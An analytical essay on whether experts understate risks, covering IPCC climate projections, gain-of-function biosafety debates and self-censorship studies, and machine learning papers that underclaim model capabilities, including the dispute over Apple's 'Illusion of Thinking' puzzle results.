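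Suppose most members of a panel think a quantity lies between 1 and 10, but some think it could be as high as 100. The panel reports 1 to 10 because everyone agrees those values are possible. That range can exclude even the members' average estimate. If eight of ten members expect a value of 5 and two expect 50, the average is 14.

Nearly everyone in the debate over West Antarctica accepted that the ice sheet could disintegrate as the climate warmed. Some thought this was a distant prospect, others thought it could happen much sooner, and a third group would not give an estimate. The IPCC reported a long-term risk because they could all agree on that. Oppenheimer and colleagues also found underestimation in assessments of acid rain and the ozone hole. They recommend that panels stop treating consensus as a goal and describe substantive disagreements and the reasons for them.

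The need for agreement can explain understated warnings with fewer assumptions about scientists' psychology than an aversion to drama requires. Agreement removes both unusually high and unusually low estimates, but for many risks the high ones lie much further from the middle, so removing both lowers the average. This effect should influence committees more than individuals, and Brysse and colleagues suspected such a difference from the West Antarctic case. Academic scientists working alone can win attention by disagreeing with prominent colleagues.

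### Avoiding drama, or avoiding guesses?

In *The best case for worst case scenarios*, a post on the blog RealClimate, the climate modeller Gavin Schmidt (2019) calls the evidence for a bias against drama "weak tea". He thinks the ice-sheet case shows that scientists prefer quantitative reasoning to qualitative reasoning, and the 1992 ozone forecast shows that they should state more clearly what a prediction depends on. Many scientists have made dramatic predictions, including some who extrapolated a curve to predict that Arctic sea ice would soon vanish. Schmidt says he criticised them because their claims had no physical basis, not out of fear of drama. He also complains that the theory is hard to refute, because a reticent scientist would not admit to being reticent.

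These two explanations differ on how scientists would treat uncertain effects that improve the outlook. Scientists who dislike drama should readily include them, while scientists who dislike guessing should leave them out too. The 1990 IPCC report provides a partial test. In Science Feedback's review, Alexis Berg suggested that the report's projections were too high partly because they left out aerosols, airborne particles that cool the climate. That omission made the outlook seem more alarming, which supports Schmidt's explanation. But this is only one example, and Berg also cited overestimated emissions as a reason for the error.

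A preference for calculation can still lead the public to underestimate risk, just as a bias against drama can. Urs Neu, commenting on Schmidt's post, argued that when scientists discuss worst cases, they neglect developments their models handle badly. If most of the poorly understood processes would make things worse, leaving them all out produces too low an estimate. The remedy is different, however. When scientists have no number to give, asking for a rough range or labelling the published figure a minimum might help, but promising them anonymity would not.

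Another commenter, signing as Stefan, mostly agreed with Schmidt but thought dramatic predictions were rarer than the post implied. He argued that people who have lived in a stable world find it hard to imagine a very different one, and that scientists who take bold positions risk ridicule. Neither he nor Schmidt counted cautious and dramatic claims, which would be necessary to settle the dispute.

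### The temperature record

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake, Abbott and Schmidt, 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, from models published between 1970 and 2001, with the warming that followed, up to 2017 at the latest. Ten were consistent with the measurements, four projected too much warming and three too little.

A climate model's projections can be wrong because its physics is wrong or because people emit more or less than modellers assumed. To separate these causes, the researchers compared how much warming each model produced for a given change in the Earth's energy balance. On this measure, 14 of the 17 models agreed with observations, two produced too much warming and one produced too little. If modellers had been biasing their results downwards, more of the models that disagreed should have produced too little warming.

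Hansen's 1988 model, the basis of his most prominent warning, correctly predicted warming but slightly overstated its pace. He later wrote that the world reached 1°C of warming about five years later than the model predicted, because the model was too sensitive to carbon dioxide.

The evidence for understatement is weaker still for an estimate that Brysse and colleagues thought the IPCC had neglected. A 2005 experiment gave a probability of nearly 5% that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by more than 8°C, and they noted that the IPCC's 2007 report hardly pursued the implications. A major review in 2020 combined historical measurements, evidence from the distant past and studies of physical processes, and concluded that the warming would very probably be between about 2.2°C and 4.9°C. In hindsight, the IPCC seems to have been right to pay little attention to warming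 of more than 8°C.

More recently the IPCC had to deal with models that were too alarming. *Climate simulations* (2022), a comment in *Nature*, called this the "hot model" problem. *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022), a Carbon Brief article by the same researchers, reports that 18% of the newest generation of models warmed by more than 5°C when carbon dioxide doubled. Many of the very sensitive models reproduced past temperatures poorly. The IPCC therefore gave them less weight, which lowered its projections for 2100 by 0.2°C to 0.7°C compared with a simple average of the models.

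Here the IPCC had evidence that the frightening results were less reliable, although the outcome alone could look like another case of scientists trimming such results. The episode also complicates Freudenburg and Muselli's newspaper test, which treated reports that climate change was worse than expected as a sign of earlier underestimation. According to the *Nature* comment, as quoted in Reason, "worse than we thought" results often came from the hot models.

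Simpson, Shaw and colleagues reviewed a much wider range of climate trends in *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations* (2025). Most models reproduce the long-term rise in global temperature, but they underestimate how quickly the planet's energy imbalance has grown since 2001 and overestimate the warming of the lower atmosphere in the tropics. Oreskes had again argued that models understate the problem in *Downplaying the Pace of Arctic Warming* (2022), but Simpson and colleagues found that the Arctic's warming since satellite records began falls within the models' range. The models may understate how much faster the Arctic has warmed than the rest of the planet, but natural variation probably widened that difference in recent decades.

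### Sea level, three decades on

Sea level was the strongest part of the case for understatement, but newer comparisons have weakened it. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* describes a 2025 paper by Torbjörn Törnqvist and others that checked the IPCC's second report, from the mid-1990s, against three decades of satellite data. heise online's *Climate change* gives the report's most likely value as a rise of 8 cm and the satellite measurement as 9 cm.

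The IPCC underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by about 2 cm, a larger error than in its total, so it must have overestimated the other sources by roughly 1 cm. SciTechDaily adds that ice flowed from Greenland into the ocean faster than forecasters had expected. That fits Hansen's complaint about the part of the problem scientists understood least. But Camargo's *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations* found that regional projections tended to overestimate the part of the rise that comes from added water, although they agreed with measurements over 96% of the ocean's area.

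These results seem to conflict with the 2001 projection, which was far too low for 1993 to 2006. The length of the comparison may partly explain the difference, since a few unusual years matter much more over 13 years than over 30. Someone could easily support either side by choosing which report and period to cite.

IPCC projections once left out rapid ice loss, but they now consider a catastrophic collapse of part of the ice sheets before 2100 as an uncertain, low-likelihood possibility. Sea level rise has also accelerated, from an average of 3.4 mm a year since 1993 to about 3.8 mm a year since 2018, though the recent figure has a wide uncertainty range.

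Hansen may still prove right about the long run. According to *Already Too Warm for the Ice Sheets* (2025), sea level was probably several metres higher than today about 125,000 years ago, when the planet was 0.5°C to 1.5°C warmer than before industrialisation. In 2024 it was 1.47°C warmer. The ancient sea level is evidence of how much ice a warm climate can eventually melt, but it does not show that sea level could rise several metres within a century.

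### The price of false alarms

The IPCC's reports may have understated some risks, but other people were predicting the end of the world. *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021) summarizes work by David Rode and Paul Fischbeck of Carnegie Mellon University, who collected 79 predictions of climate-caused apocalypse made since 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 had passed, and none had come true. Forecasters before 2000 put the disaster an average of 22 years ahead, and those after 2000 put it 21 years ahead.

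The failure rate is less informative than it seems, because no one could observe a forecast of the apocalypse coming true. Rode and Fischbeck also set out to collect extreme predictions, so their list cannot show whether the typical climate scientist exaggerates. More usefully, they found that scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their forecasts, while other people did so in less than half. Forecasts that gave a date without uncertainty also appeared more often in web searches. The public could therefore have heard mostly overconfident alarm while experts were describing the danger cautiously.

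Exaggeration can also enter the scientific literature. An essay in Asterisk argues that researchers have treated a scenario called RCP8.5 as "business as usual", although it assumes that coal use per person will increase sixfold by 2100. Thousands of papers a year rely on it. The essay also describes a study that estimated climate change had made an Indian heat wave 30 times more likely and about 1°C hotter. Both numbers can be correct, since a small shift in average temperature makes rare extremes much more common, but a writer can alarm or calm readers by choosing which one to quote.

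Ball (2007), in *When it's right to be reticent*, defends the scientists who thought in the late 1980s that Hansen was drawing conclusions too soon. Ball thinks they were right to hold back because they could not yet rule out natural variation, even though Hansen's view later prevailed. He believes that science loses credibility when it claims false certainty, and that scientists should feel free to share hunches as individuals but not as spokespeople for their community.

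That is a good reason not to claim proof too early. It is a weaker reason for silence from people who would have written "probably" on a secret ballot, because they could have said so in public without claiming certainty. The ozone episode suggests why they might not have wanted to speak up.

Oreskes and Lewandowsky (2015), in *Reticence, Accuracy and Efficacy*, reply that reticence changes the content of science as well as its tone. Their example is the supposed "pause" in global warming. Contrarians said warming had stopped, and scientists answering them adopted the word "pause", though Oreskes and Lewandowsky say the evidence showed none. They want scientists to aim for accuracy and be neither conservative nor adventurous. This advice does not help much when the evidence supports a wide range, and the IPCC's scientists in 2007 also believed they were being accurate.

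### What carries over to machine learning

The climate record gives little support to the idea that a whole field will bias its forecasts downwards. Where scientists had good theory and data, as with global temperature, some forecasts were too high and others too low. The evidence of understatement is stronger for ice sheets, which scientists could not model well, and for joint reports, which required their agreement. Machine learning researchers also find some dangers easier to measure than others. They can count how often a model gives a wrong answer, but have no comparable way to measure the chance of losing control of a much more capable system. If they report only the risks they can measure, readers may conclude that the others are small, as newspaper readers did with the 2007 sea-level range.

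Climate scientists could limit that problem in a way AI researchers cannot. They knew from physics what they were leaving out and roughly how large it could be. The 1990 IPCC report described enough West Antarctic ice to raise sea level by about five metres, even though it called a major outflow unlikely within a century. No theory gives a similar upper limit for the harm a future AI system might do, or converts its test scores into a probability of catastrophe. This makes both understatement and exaggeration harder to correct.

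Long records also matter. Scientists needed about 30 years of satellite data to show that a projection from the 1990s had been roughly right, but an AI system may be obsolete within a year. The IPCC has published its projections since 1990 in a form that others can score, while international assessments of AI safety are only a few years old and have no comparable record. Their contributors may face the same pressure to find wording that everyone accepts, so it helps to look at the range of opinion among them as well as the agreed conclusion.

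The two fields differ most in who employs their researchers. Most of the scientists who warned about the climate worked for universities or governments. The fossil fuel industry could attack Santer's work and reputation, but it did not pay his salary. Government employers can also interfere, and Ball mentions that Hansen had to fight for his right to speak. But many leading machine learning researchers work for the companies whose products they would be warning about. Those companies can review their papers before publication and control their access to the most capable models, so AI researchers can face pressure from their own managers, while climate scientists faced it mostly from outside.

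## Biosafety: self-censorship in a field that makes its own hazards

Virologists who alter dangerous viruses are in much the same position as researchers who train the most capable AI models. Both create the hazard, understand it better than almost anyone else, and need other people's money and permission to continue. A virologist who says publicly that an experiment could start a pandemic may be arguing for an end to their own project and their colleagues' projects. Climate scientists who warned about rising seas had no hazardous experiments for a government to shut down. The analogy with AI is imperfect, since many virologists work at universities, while AI companies can bind their staff with confidentiality agreements.

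Most of the dispute concerns gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or enhanced ability. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), the term entered policy debates in 2011 because of two projects that produced an H5N1 bird flu virus able to pass between mammals. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had paid for both. Supporters say such experiments help scientists prepare vaccines for mutations that may arise naturally. Critics say that safer methods, such as computer modelling, could be as effective, and that a laboratory accident could harm people around the world.

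### Withholding methods and withholding doubts

The bird flu papers are the best-known case of biologists considering whether to withhold methods. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) describes how the virologist Michael Imperiale and more than a dozen colleagues advised redacting some of the details. Redaction proved unworkable, so they had to choose between full publication and none, and both papers eventually appeared in full. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reports that researchers had meanwhile voluntarily stopped working on the virus and did not resume until early 2013.

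Redacting a method withholds the instructions but draws attention to the danger, and anyone who followed the debate learned that experts thought the virus might be a threat. When a virologist privately doubts that laboratories are safe enough and says nothing, there is no visible sign that anything was withheld. A machine learning researcher might similarly omit the prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, for fear of helping criminals, or be reticent about the danger itself by omitting their own doubts that the safeguards work.

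Clark and colleagues define scientific censorship broadly enough to include the redaction of sound methods. They accept that it may be reasonable to weigh the harm before publishing work that increases the risk of a pandemic or nuclear war. But they want scientists to measure such harms openly instead of leaving the decision to a few editors' intuitions. They also cite some evidence that people overestimate how much harm research will do.

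### What scientists admit to holding back

The sociologist Joanna Kempner and her colleagues interviewed 41 American researchers for "Forbidden Knowledge", a 2005 paper in *Science*. The researchers came from prestigious departments in seven fields, including molecular biology, genetics and computer science. About 42% said their work had been a target of public censure, according to Bioethics Today's *What Scientists Will Not Touch?*. CBS News reported that half felt constrained by formal limits, such as the ban on federal funding for most embryonic stem cell research, and more than half by informal or unspoken rules.

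The interviewers asked people to recall occasions when they had suppressed inquiry, according to HealthDay's *Scientists Shy Away From Controversial Research*. This method is good for learning how self-censorship happens but poor for learning how common it is. *Forbidden Knowledge* (Kempner, Merz and Bosk, 2011), a longer paper based on the interviews, also uses "forbidden knowledge" to mean knowledge that people consider too sensitive, dangerous or taboo to produce. That definition would cover both someone who avoids a topic because it offends people and someone who avoids it because it could kill people.

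Kempner's next study followed a political attack on NIH grants. In 2003 the US House of Representatives came within two votes of cancelling five grants, four of them for research on sexual behaviour. A few months later a congressional staff member mistakenly sent NIH a list of more than 250 grants, which a conservative Christian lobbying group said it had compiled. NIH reviewed the grants, defended them and cancelled none. For *The Chilling Effect* (2008), Kempner interviewed 30 of the researchers concerned and then surveyed all 162, of whom 82 replied.

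Although nobody had lost a grant, 51% said they now removed "red flag" words such as "gay" or "needle-exchange" from the titles and abstracts of their applications. One respondent now wrote "women at risk" instead of "sex workers". NIH's own project officers often recommended such changes. Another 17% had dropped studies or decided not to renew them, and 7% had reframed studies to make them less sensitive, for example by studying married heterosexual couples. Four people changed jobs because of the controversy, and one of them left academic research.

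Most respondents (71%) agreed that the controversy had created a chilling effect, but only 34% thought it had reduced their own chances of getting NIH funding. Kempner's explanation is that they felt safe because they were already censoring themselves. Asking people whether they fear punishment can therefore understate the pressure they are under. For example, an AI researcher who has never written about extinction could truthfully report that nobody has ever threatened their funding over it.

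The study had no comparison group, and respondents were recalling decisions from two or three years earlier, so it cannot show that the attack caused the changes. Participation bias could run in either direction, since three people declined to take part because they feared someone would subpoena the data, while eight were enthusiastic about the project. Some researchers were defiant. About 10% felt pride on learning they were on the list, and another 37% felt pride mixed with anxiety and anger, but even researchers who said the attack had strengthened their commitment censored themselves. Tenure made no clear difference in this study or in the later survey of psychologists, though a difference could easily have gone undetected in this study's sample of 82.

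These researchers were hiding the subject of their work from politicians, rather than a danger it posed. The study is good evidence that scientists will change what they write when their funding seems at risk, even if the threat is never carried out, but it does not show that virologists or AI researchers conceal hazards.

Clark and colleagues' 2023 paper doesn't show that either. It is a review and an argument, and its figures come from other people's surveys. In one survey of American academics, 25% said they were very or extremely likely to self-censor in academic publications, and 34% had felt pressure from peers to avoid controversial research. But Clark and colleagues note that censorship is more common in the social sciences and humanities than in the natural sciences, so these percentages may not apply to virology. The paper is more useful for its account of motives. A virologist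 might keep quiet about a colleague's sloppy laboratory to protect the colleague, or because a public row could delay a vaccine. Either choice would feel more like decency than cowardice, so a promise of anonymity might not persuade the virologist to speak.

### The rival statements of 2014

In the summer of 2014, after safety failures involving smallpox, anthrax and bird flu at US government laboratories, scientists argued openly about whether gain-of-function research was safe. On 14 July the Cambridge Working Group (2014) said that researchers should curtail experiments creating potential pandemic pathogens until there was a quantitative, objective and credible assessment of the risks and benefits. Its 18 original signatories, four of whom worked at schools of public health, included the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, the microbiologist David Relman and the Nobel laureate Richard Roberts.

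Two weeks later, 36 researchers calling themselves Scientists for Science replied that biologists could study dangerous pathogens safely and needed to do so. They thought the benefits of such research were often unexpected and slow to appear, and so hard to weigh accurately against the risks. Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, the scientists most closely associated with gain-of-function work, both signed. Paul Duprex, one of the organisers, told CIDRAP in *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens* that the group saw two options, keeping their heads down or explaining why their research mattered. Evidently, people who thought the danger was small had also felt some pressure to stay silent.

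The scientists with the most to lose from a halt were therefore among those who declared the work safe. Self-interest could explain this, but so could their knowledge of their own laboratories' precautions, or the fact that people who worry about making viruses more transmissible tend not to choose that career. We can't tell from the two statements which explanation is right.

Imperiale signed both. In NIH's *Gain of Function Deliberative Process Written Public Comments* (2022), he and a co-author, who had also signed the Cambridge statement, explained that they saw important benefits in the research but worried about its safety. They most strongly supported the call for discussion, and neither had ever backed a moratorium. Yet the Cambridge statement said researchers should curtail the experiments until someone had assessed them. A signature on an open letter, including one about AI, is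 evidently only a rough guide to what the signatory believes.

The Cambridge group said incidents with regulated pathogens were occurring more than twice a week on average. Official figures make that plausible. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* cites 639 release reports made to the US Centers for Disease Control from 2004 to 2010, or about 1.8 a week. Only 11 involved infections, none of which were fatal or spread to anyone else.

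Either side could have quoted these numbers, but they say little about a rare disaster. If each incident had a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting an outbreak, there would still be a 53% chance of seeing none in 639 incidents. At the same rate of incidents, about 91 a year, that risk would mean one outbreak roughly every 11 years. (The true risk is probably much lower for most of these incidents, because few laboratories handle viruses that could cause a pandemic.)

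### Permission to continue

In October 2014 the White House paused funding for some gain-of-function research on influenza and two coronavirus diseases, SARS and MERS. The US health department introduced a review process in December 2017 that allowed it to fund such work again. No other federal agency adopted such a process.

People also disagreed about which experiments the pause covered. In one NIH-funded project at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, researchers inserted spike proteins from eight coronaviruses into a bat coronavirus and found that the modified virus could infect human cells. Some critics thought the pause should have applied. Others replied that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the experiment had not enhanced it. NIH reportedly agreed that the project fell outside the rules. A disagreement like this can make a field look safer even if everyone involved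 says what they believe. AI companies face similar choices when they define the capabilities that would require them to stop.

A presidential order in May 2025 again suspended this research, and a permanent policy followed in July 2026. That policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), bans federal funding for work that makes a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or better at evading immunity, among other things, if the result could seriously damage society. An independent body must review projects that might meet this definition. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept suspended work on hold until the agency issued its own guidance.

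Forty projects had been on hold since 2025, about half of them related to tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall said the government intended the policy to chill all research on infectious disease. Lipsitch, who had long wanted tighter rules, thought the policy could be too strict or too lax. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology warned that the ban would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks.

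Under the policy, researchers judge their own work first and must state in writing whether a proposed study is dangerous or potentially dangerous. Researchers who deliberately make a false denial can lose their federal life sciences funding for up to five years, and the review body may audit up to 25% of denials each year.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that reviewers would ban a planned study. Declaring the danger carries an expected loss of 0.3 grants, plus a delay of perhaps 90 days. If auditors checked 25% of denials, and every audit caught the omission and led to a penalty worth five grants, keeping quiet would carry an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.25 × 5, or about 0.38 grants. If they checked only 10%, the expected loss would be 0.15 grants, and the researcher would do better to keep quiet. Funding agencies are also supposed to check every declaration, which makes keeping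 quiet riskier. Kempner's grant holders suggest a way to lose less, which is to redesign or reword the study until it no longer sounds dangerous.

### Accidents that go unreported

Laboratory accidents offer a more direct way to compare what happened with what people reported. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) lists 309 infections, eight of them fatal, and 16 pathogen escapes found in journals and public databases. One escape, from a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, infected 10,528 people with brucellosis, a bacterial disease. The reviewers warn that their count may be far too low because it relies on voluntary reporting.

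Canada gives some idea of how much the review missed. Blacksell and colleagues found three Canadian infections in nearly 22 years. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022), written at the country's public health agency, described nine incidents that led to infections in six years, a yearly rate about 11 times as high. With so few cases, the ratio could easily be off by a factor of two or more, and some of the later infections may have been too recent to appear in journals when the reviewers searched.

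Asking laboratories directly also turns up more infections. A 1951 survey of about 5,000 laboratories, cited by Blacksell and colleagues, found 1,342 infections, more than four times the 309 in their own worldwide review, although laboratories were less careful then. The United States accounted for 238 of the 309, which probably reflects who investigates and publishes as much as whose laboratories are dangerous. Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* found that few countries require laboratories to report accidents.

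Much of this underreporting may not involve fear or concealment. A technician with diarrhoea may never learn whether the cause was a laboratory culture or a restaurant meal. But because most accidents go unrecorded, even frank virologists may mistakenly say that accidents are rare.

Making incident reports public might help, or it might discourage people from filing them. Outsiders can currently use freedom of information requests to obtain incident reports sent to NIH. A draft policy from NIH (2026) would make institutions post all incident reports on their public websites, including reports of minor accidents that they would no longer have to send to the agency. A laboratory head who expects local journalists to read each report would have a new reason to decide that a small spill isn't worth writing up.

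### Private messages about the origin of COVID-19

In March 2020 Kristian Andersen, Andrew Rambaut, Ian Lipkin, Edward Holmes and Robert Garry published *The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2* in *Nature Medicine*. They concluded that the virus was not a laboratory construct and wrote that they did not believe any laboratory-based scenario was plausible. Their emails and chat messages later became public, many through a congressional investigation, so outsiders can compare what several scientists told each other with what they published within weeks.

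At the end of January 2020 Andersen told Anthony Fauci, head of the NIH institute for infectious diseases, that some features of the virus might look engineered. In early February he told his co-authors that an escape from a laboratory was likely, because researchers in Wuhan were already doing this type of work. Rambaut worried about the uproar if serious scientists accused China of even an accidental release. He suggested that they attribute the virus to natural processes, since they had no evidence of deliberate engineering and could not tell natural evolution from an escape. Andersen called that reasonable, though he disliked bringing politics into science.

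Andersen and Garry told Congress in 2023 that evidence had changed their minds. They pointed to coronaviruses from pangolins, in which the part of the spike protein that attaches to cells closely resembled the one in the new virus. This showed that a feature they had found suspicious could evolve in nature. They described the early messages as scientists testing ideas, and denied that Fauci had pushed them towards a conclusion.

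The reply works well against anyone who only compares the February messages with the March paper, because a lot could change in six weeks in early 2020. It works less well for April, a month after publication, when Andersen told colleagues he was still not fully convinced that the virus had never been grown in a laboratory culture. Rambaut's message is also awkward for them, because it gives a political reason for choosing a public position. He had said they could not distinguish an escape from natural evolution, but the paper went further than he suggested and called laboratory scenarios implausible.

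That sentence therefore seems to have overstated at least one author's confidence and understated the possibility of an accident. This would be true even if the virus came from an animal. According to the Congressional Research Service, a House subcommittee divided along party lines over the virus's origin in December 2024. The majority thought a laboratory or research accident was likely, while the minority considered both an accident and an animal origin plausible. The messages don't establish where the virus came from, and they show the reasoning of five people, few of whom had careers that depended on making viruses more dangerous, though Lipkin had taken a side in the earlier dispute by signing the Scientists for Science statement as a supporter.

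### The warning about mirror life

The same month, biologists warned about work that some of them had hoped to do. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA with right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, and a few laboratories had hoped to build a whole bacterium from them. In *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, 38 scientists argued that nobody should create such a bacterium without compelling evidence that it would be safe. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. Kate Adamala, one of the 38, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project.

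Relman, who had signed the Cambridge statement ten years earlier, was another of the 38. This time the warning met much less organised opposition, and in 2026 the US government included mirror organisms in its funding ban. Huxiu reports that scientists still disagree about whether a ban makes sense at this stage.

The episode is strong evidence that researchers sometimes speak up about hazards of their own making. But this warning was unusually easy to give. The scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so few people had jobs, students or grants that depended on making one. They asked funders not to restrict research on mirror-image molecules, which protected the part of the field with medical uses. The paper had 38 names on it, so no individual had to go first. The bird flu researchers of 2011 already had results, laboratories and reputations to defend, and they paused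 their work for about a year before resuming it. Researchers at AI companies are closer to the position of the bird flu researchers, because the systems they would be warning about are already on sale.

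## What machine learning papers say about capability and harm

Papers are the easiest place to look for understatement in machine learning, because anyone can search tens of thousands of them. A paper can understate risk by making AI systems look weaker than they are or by leaving out the harm they might do. An omission is harder to interpret than a mistaken claim about capability, because authors have many reasons to leave a subject out.

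### Old failures cited as current ones

In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed that the language systems of the time were easy to fool. The systems answered questions about short passages from a benchmark called SQuAD. Jia and Liang wrote a program that added a misleading sentence to each passage. For example, a passage about the winner of one football final might gain a sentence about the winner of a different final. The added sentences fooled many of the best systems but not people.

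Bowman accepts this result but objects to later papers that cited it as a fact about current systems. By then, newer models scored much higher on the original test and on two versions with added sentences. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely a model's answers match the correct ones.

| Test | ReasoNet (2017) | BERT-Base (2018) | XLNet-Base (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81 | 87 | 89 |
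| Added sentences, easier version | 50 | 72 | 77 |
| Added sentences, harder version | 39 | 64 | 69 |

On the harder version, the gap to a perfect score fell from 61 points to 31 in two years. Yet in 2020 an award-winning paper by Tal Linzen cited the 2017 result as evidence that "current deep learning systems" behave unpredictably on unfamiliar cases. Linzen's conclusion may have been partly right, since the added sentences lowered XLNet's score by 20 points. But the 2017 systems were poor evidence for it, because they predated the modern practice of pretraining models on large amounts of text.

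Slow publication makes this mistake easier. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of a 2021 conference. None examined a model released after the summer of 2019, and five examined only BERT. The median gap between a model's release and the paper analysing it was nearly three years. Researchers have good reasons to use older models, since careful analysis takes time and they want to be sure they can reproduce effects others have seen. But someone who reads the whole literature will find the successes of the newest models next to the failures of much older ones, and may wrongly conclude that the successes are an illusion.

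Bowman also criticises papers that treat scores on deliberately hard tests as measures of absolute ability. To build such a test, people write questions for a particular model and keep the ones it gets wrong. A model that answers 95% of ordinary questions correctly will score zero on a test made only from the other 5%, and similar models will also do badly. Even a careful person could score zero on a test built from questions where they disagreed with the majority, because many such disagreements are matters of judgement. A 2020 paper relied on low scores from one of these tests to claim that language models ignore negation.

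Theoretical arguments can mislead readers in a similar way. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, if meaning is a relation between language and the world outside it. By that definition, even a flawless translation program trained only on text has no access to meaning, so one cannot predict from the argument how well a program will translate. Bowman accepts the argument but found several papers citing it as though it showed that existing models perform badly.

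### Why it matters, and why researchers do it

Besides the loss of credibility with companies, Bowman worried about preparedness. Better language systems could disrupt medicine and law, make mass surveillance more effective, and in the worst case cause a catastrophe. People who want governments and researchers to prepare for this must first admit that progress is real. Bowman thought accurate reporting would be just as valuable if these fears were wrong. One foundation alone had spent more than $200 million on catastrophic risks from AI, and language researchers could help redirect such spending if they had good evidence that the risks were small.

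Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a model's failure should say what kind of model it was, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick it. Successes need no equivalent rule, because developers routinely repeat a successful test on their next model, while few people repeat a failed one. Reviewers already challenge exaggerated claims of success. If they are less suspicious of exaggerated failures, the literature will make AI look weaker than it is, much as unequal scrutiny of logging research made forests look more productive than they were.

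Bowman thinks the researchers who underclaim are mostly well-meaning people trying to counter hype. A reader who commented online on a draft thought ordinary academic motives explained the examples better. Authors in every field, including fields with no hype, exaggerate the faults of earlier methods to make their own look necessary. One of the papers Bowman criticised cited the 2017 result to introduce a new system meant to fix the problem, which is unlikely to discourage hype. Another was a broad review whose authors had probably copied an old description without checking it.

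A second commenter pointed to Delphi, a model that makes moral judgements. Its developers reported that it scored 91%, while the general-purpose model GPT-3 scored 52%, about the same as guessing. Their abstract did not mention that GPT-3 scored around 84% when they gave it better instructions and a few examples. Bowman agreed that the original explanation was too kind to some authors, but the published version still gives the reaction against hype as the cause.

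The commenters' explanation fits the examples better, although Bowman did not choose them at random. If authors are mainly promoting their own work, papers that introduce a new model should underclaim more than papers that only analyse existing ones, and a comparison of the two could test this. Either way, these researchers were not hiding a fear of AI, though they may have made it look less dangerous without thinking about danger.

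### Did reasoning models collapse?

The best-known recent dispute about understated capability began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, working at Apple, tested reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Models may have seen the answers to standard mathematics tests during training, so the researchers used four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise gradually.

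One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 8 disks need 255. In another, River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

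The models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, solved small puzzles but failed almost completely on larger ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, they failed at around 7 or 8 disks. Near that point their reasoning became shorter, although they were well short of their length limit. Giving them the solution method did not help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", though they acknowledged that puzzles cover only a narrow part of reasoning. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, treated the result as further evidence that even the newest models do not reason reliably about unfamiliar problems.

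Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, most of which was written by the AI model Claude Opus. Lawsen pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people. The models had still scored zero on them. Lawsen also argued that the longest Tower of Hanoi solutions would not fit within the models' output limits, and that some outputs included text about stopping to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, several models wrote one that worked.

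Lawsen admitted running too few trials for firm statistics. The output limit also cannot explain a collapse at 8 disks. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move (tokens are the fragments of words that models write), the solution takes about 2,550 tokens, and the models could write 64,000. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes a similar test with up to 8 disks in which no answer ran out of space.

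Accumulated small mistakes are a more plausible explanation, although a steady error rate does not fit all the results. If a model gets each token right with probability p and never corrects an error, it gets a whole answer of T tokens right with probability pᵀ. With p = 0.999, it would solve 5 disks 73% of the time, 8 disks 8% of the time, and 10 disks almost never, which would look like a sudden collapse. But Claude made its first error after more than 100 moves with 10 disks, and after fewer than 50 with 12. Shojaee and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when they removed the randomness from its choice of words, although a model can make mistakes without any randomness.

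In a revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking*, Apple's researchers dropped the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They maintained their conclusion because the models had already failed to get three pairs across the river, which takes only 11 moves. But *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Apple had not. The model had little trouble with the two-person boat that Apple had used for three pairs, and it reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four. On the Tower of Hanoi, however, it still failed at around 8 disks, even when asked for only a few moves at a time.

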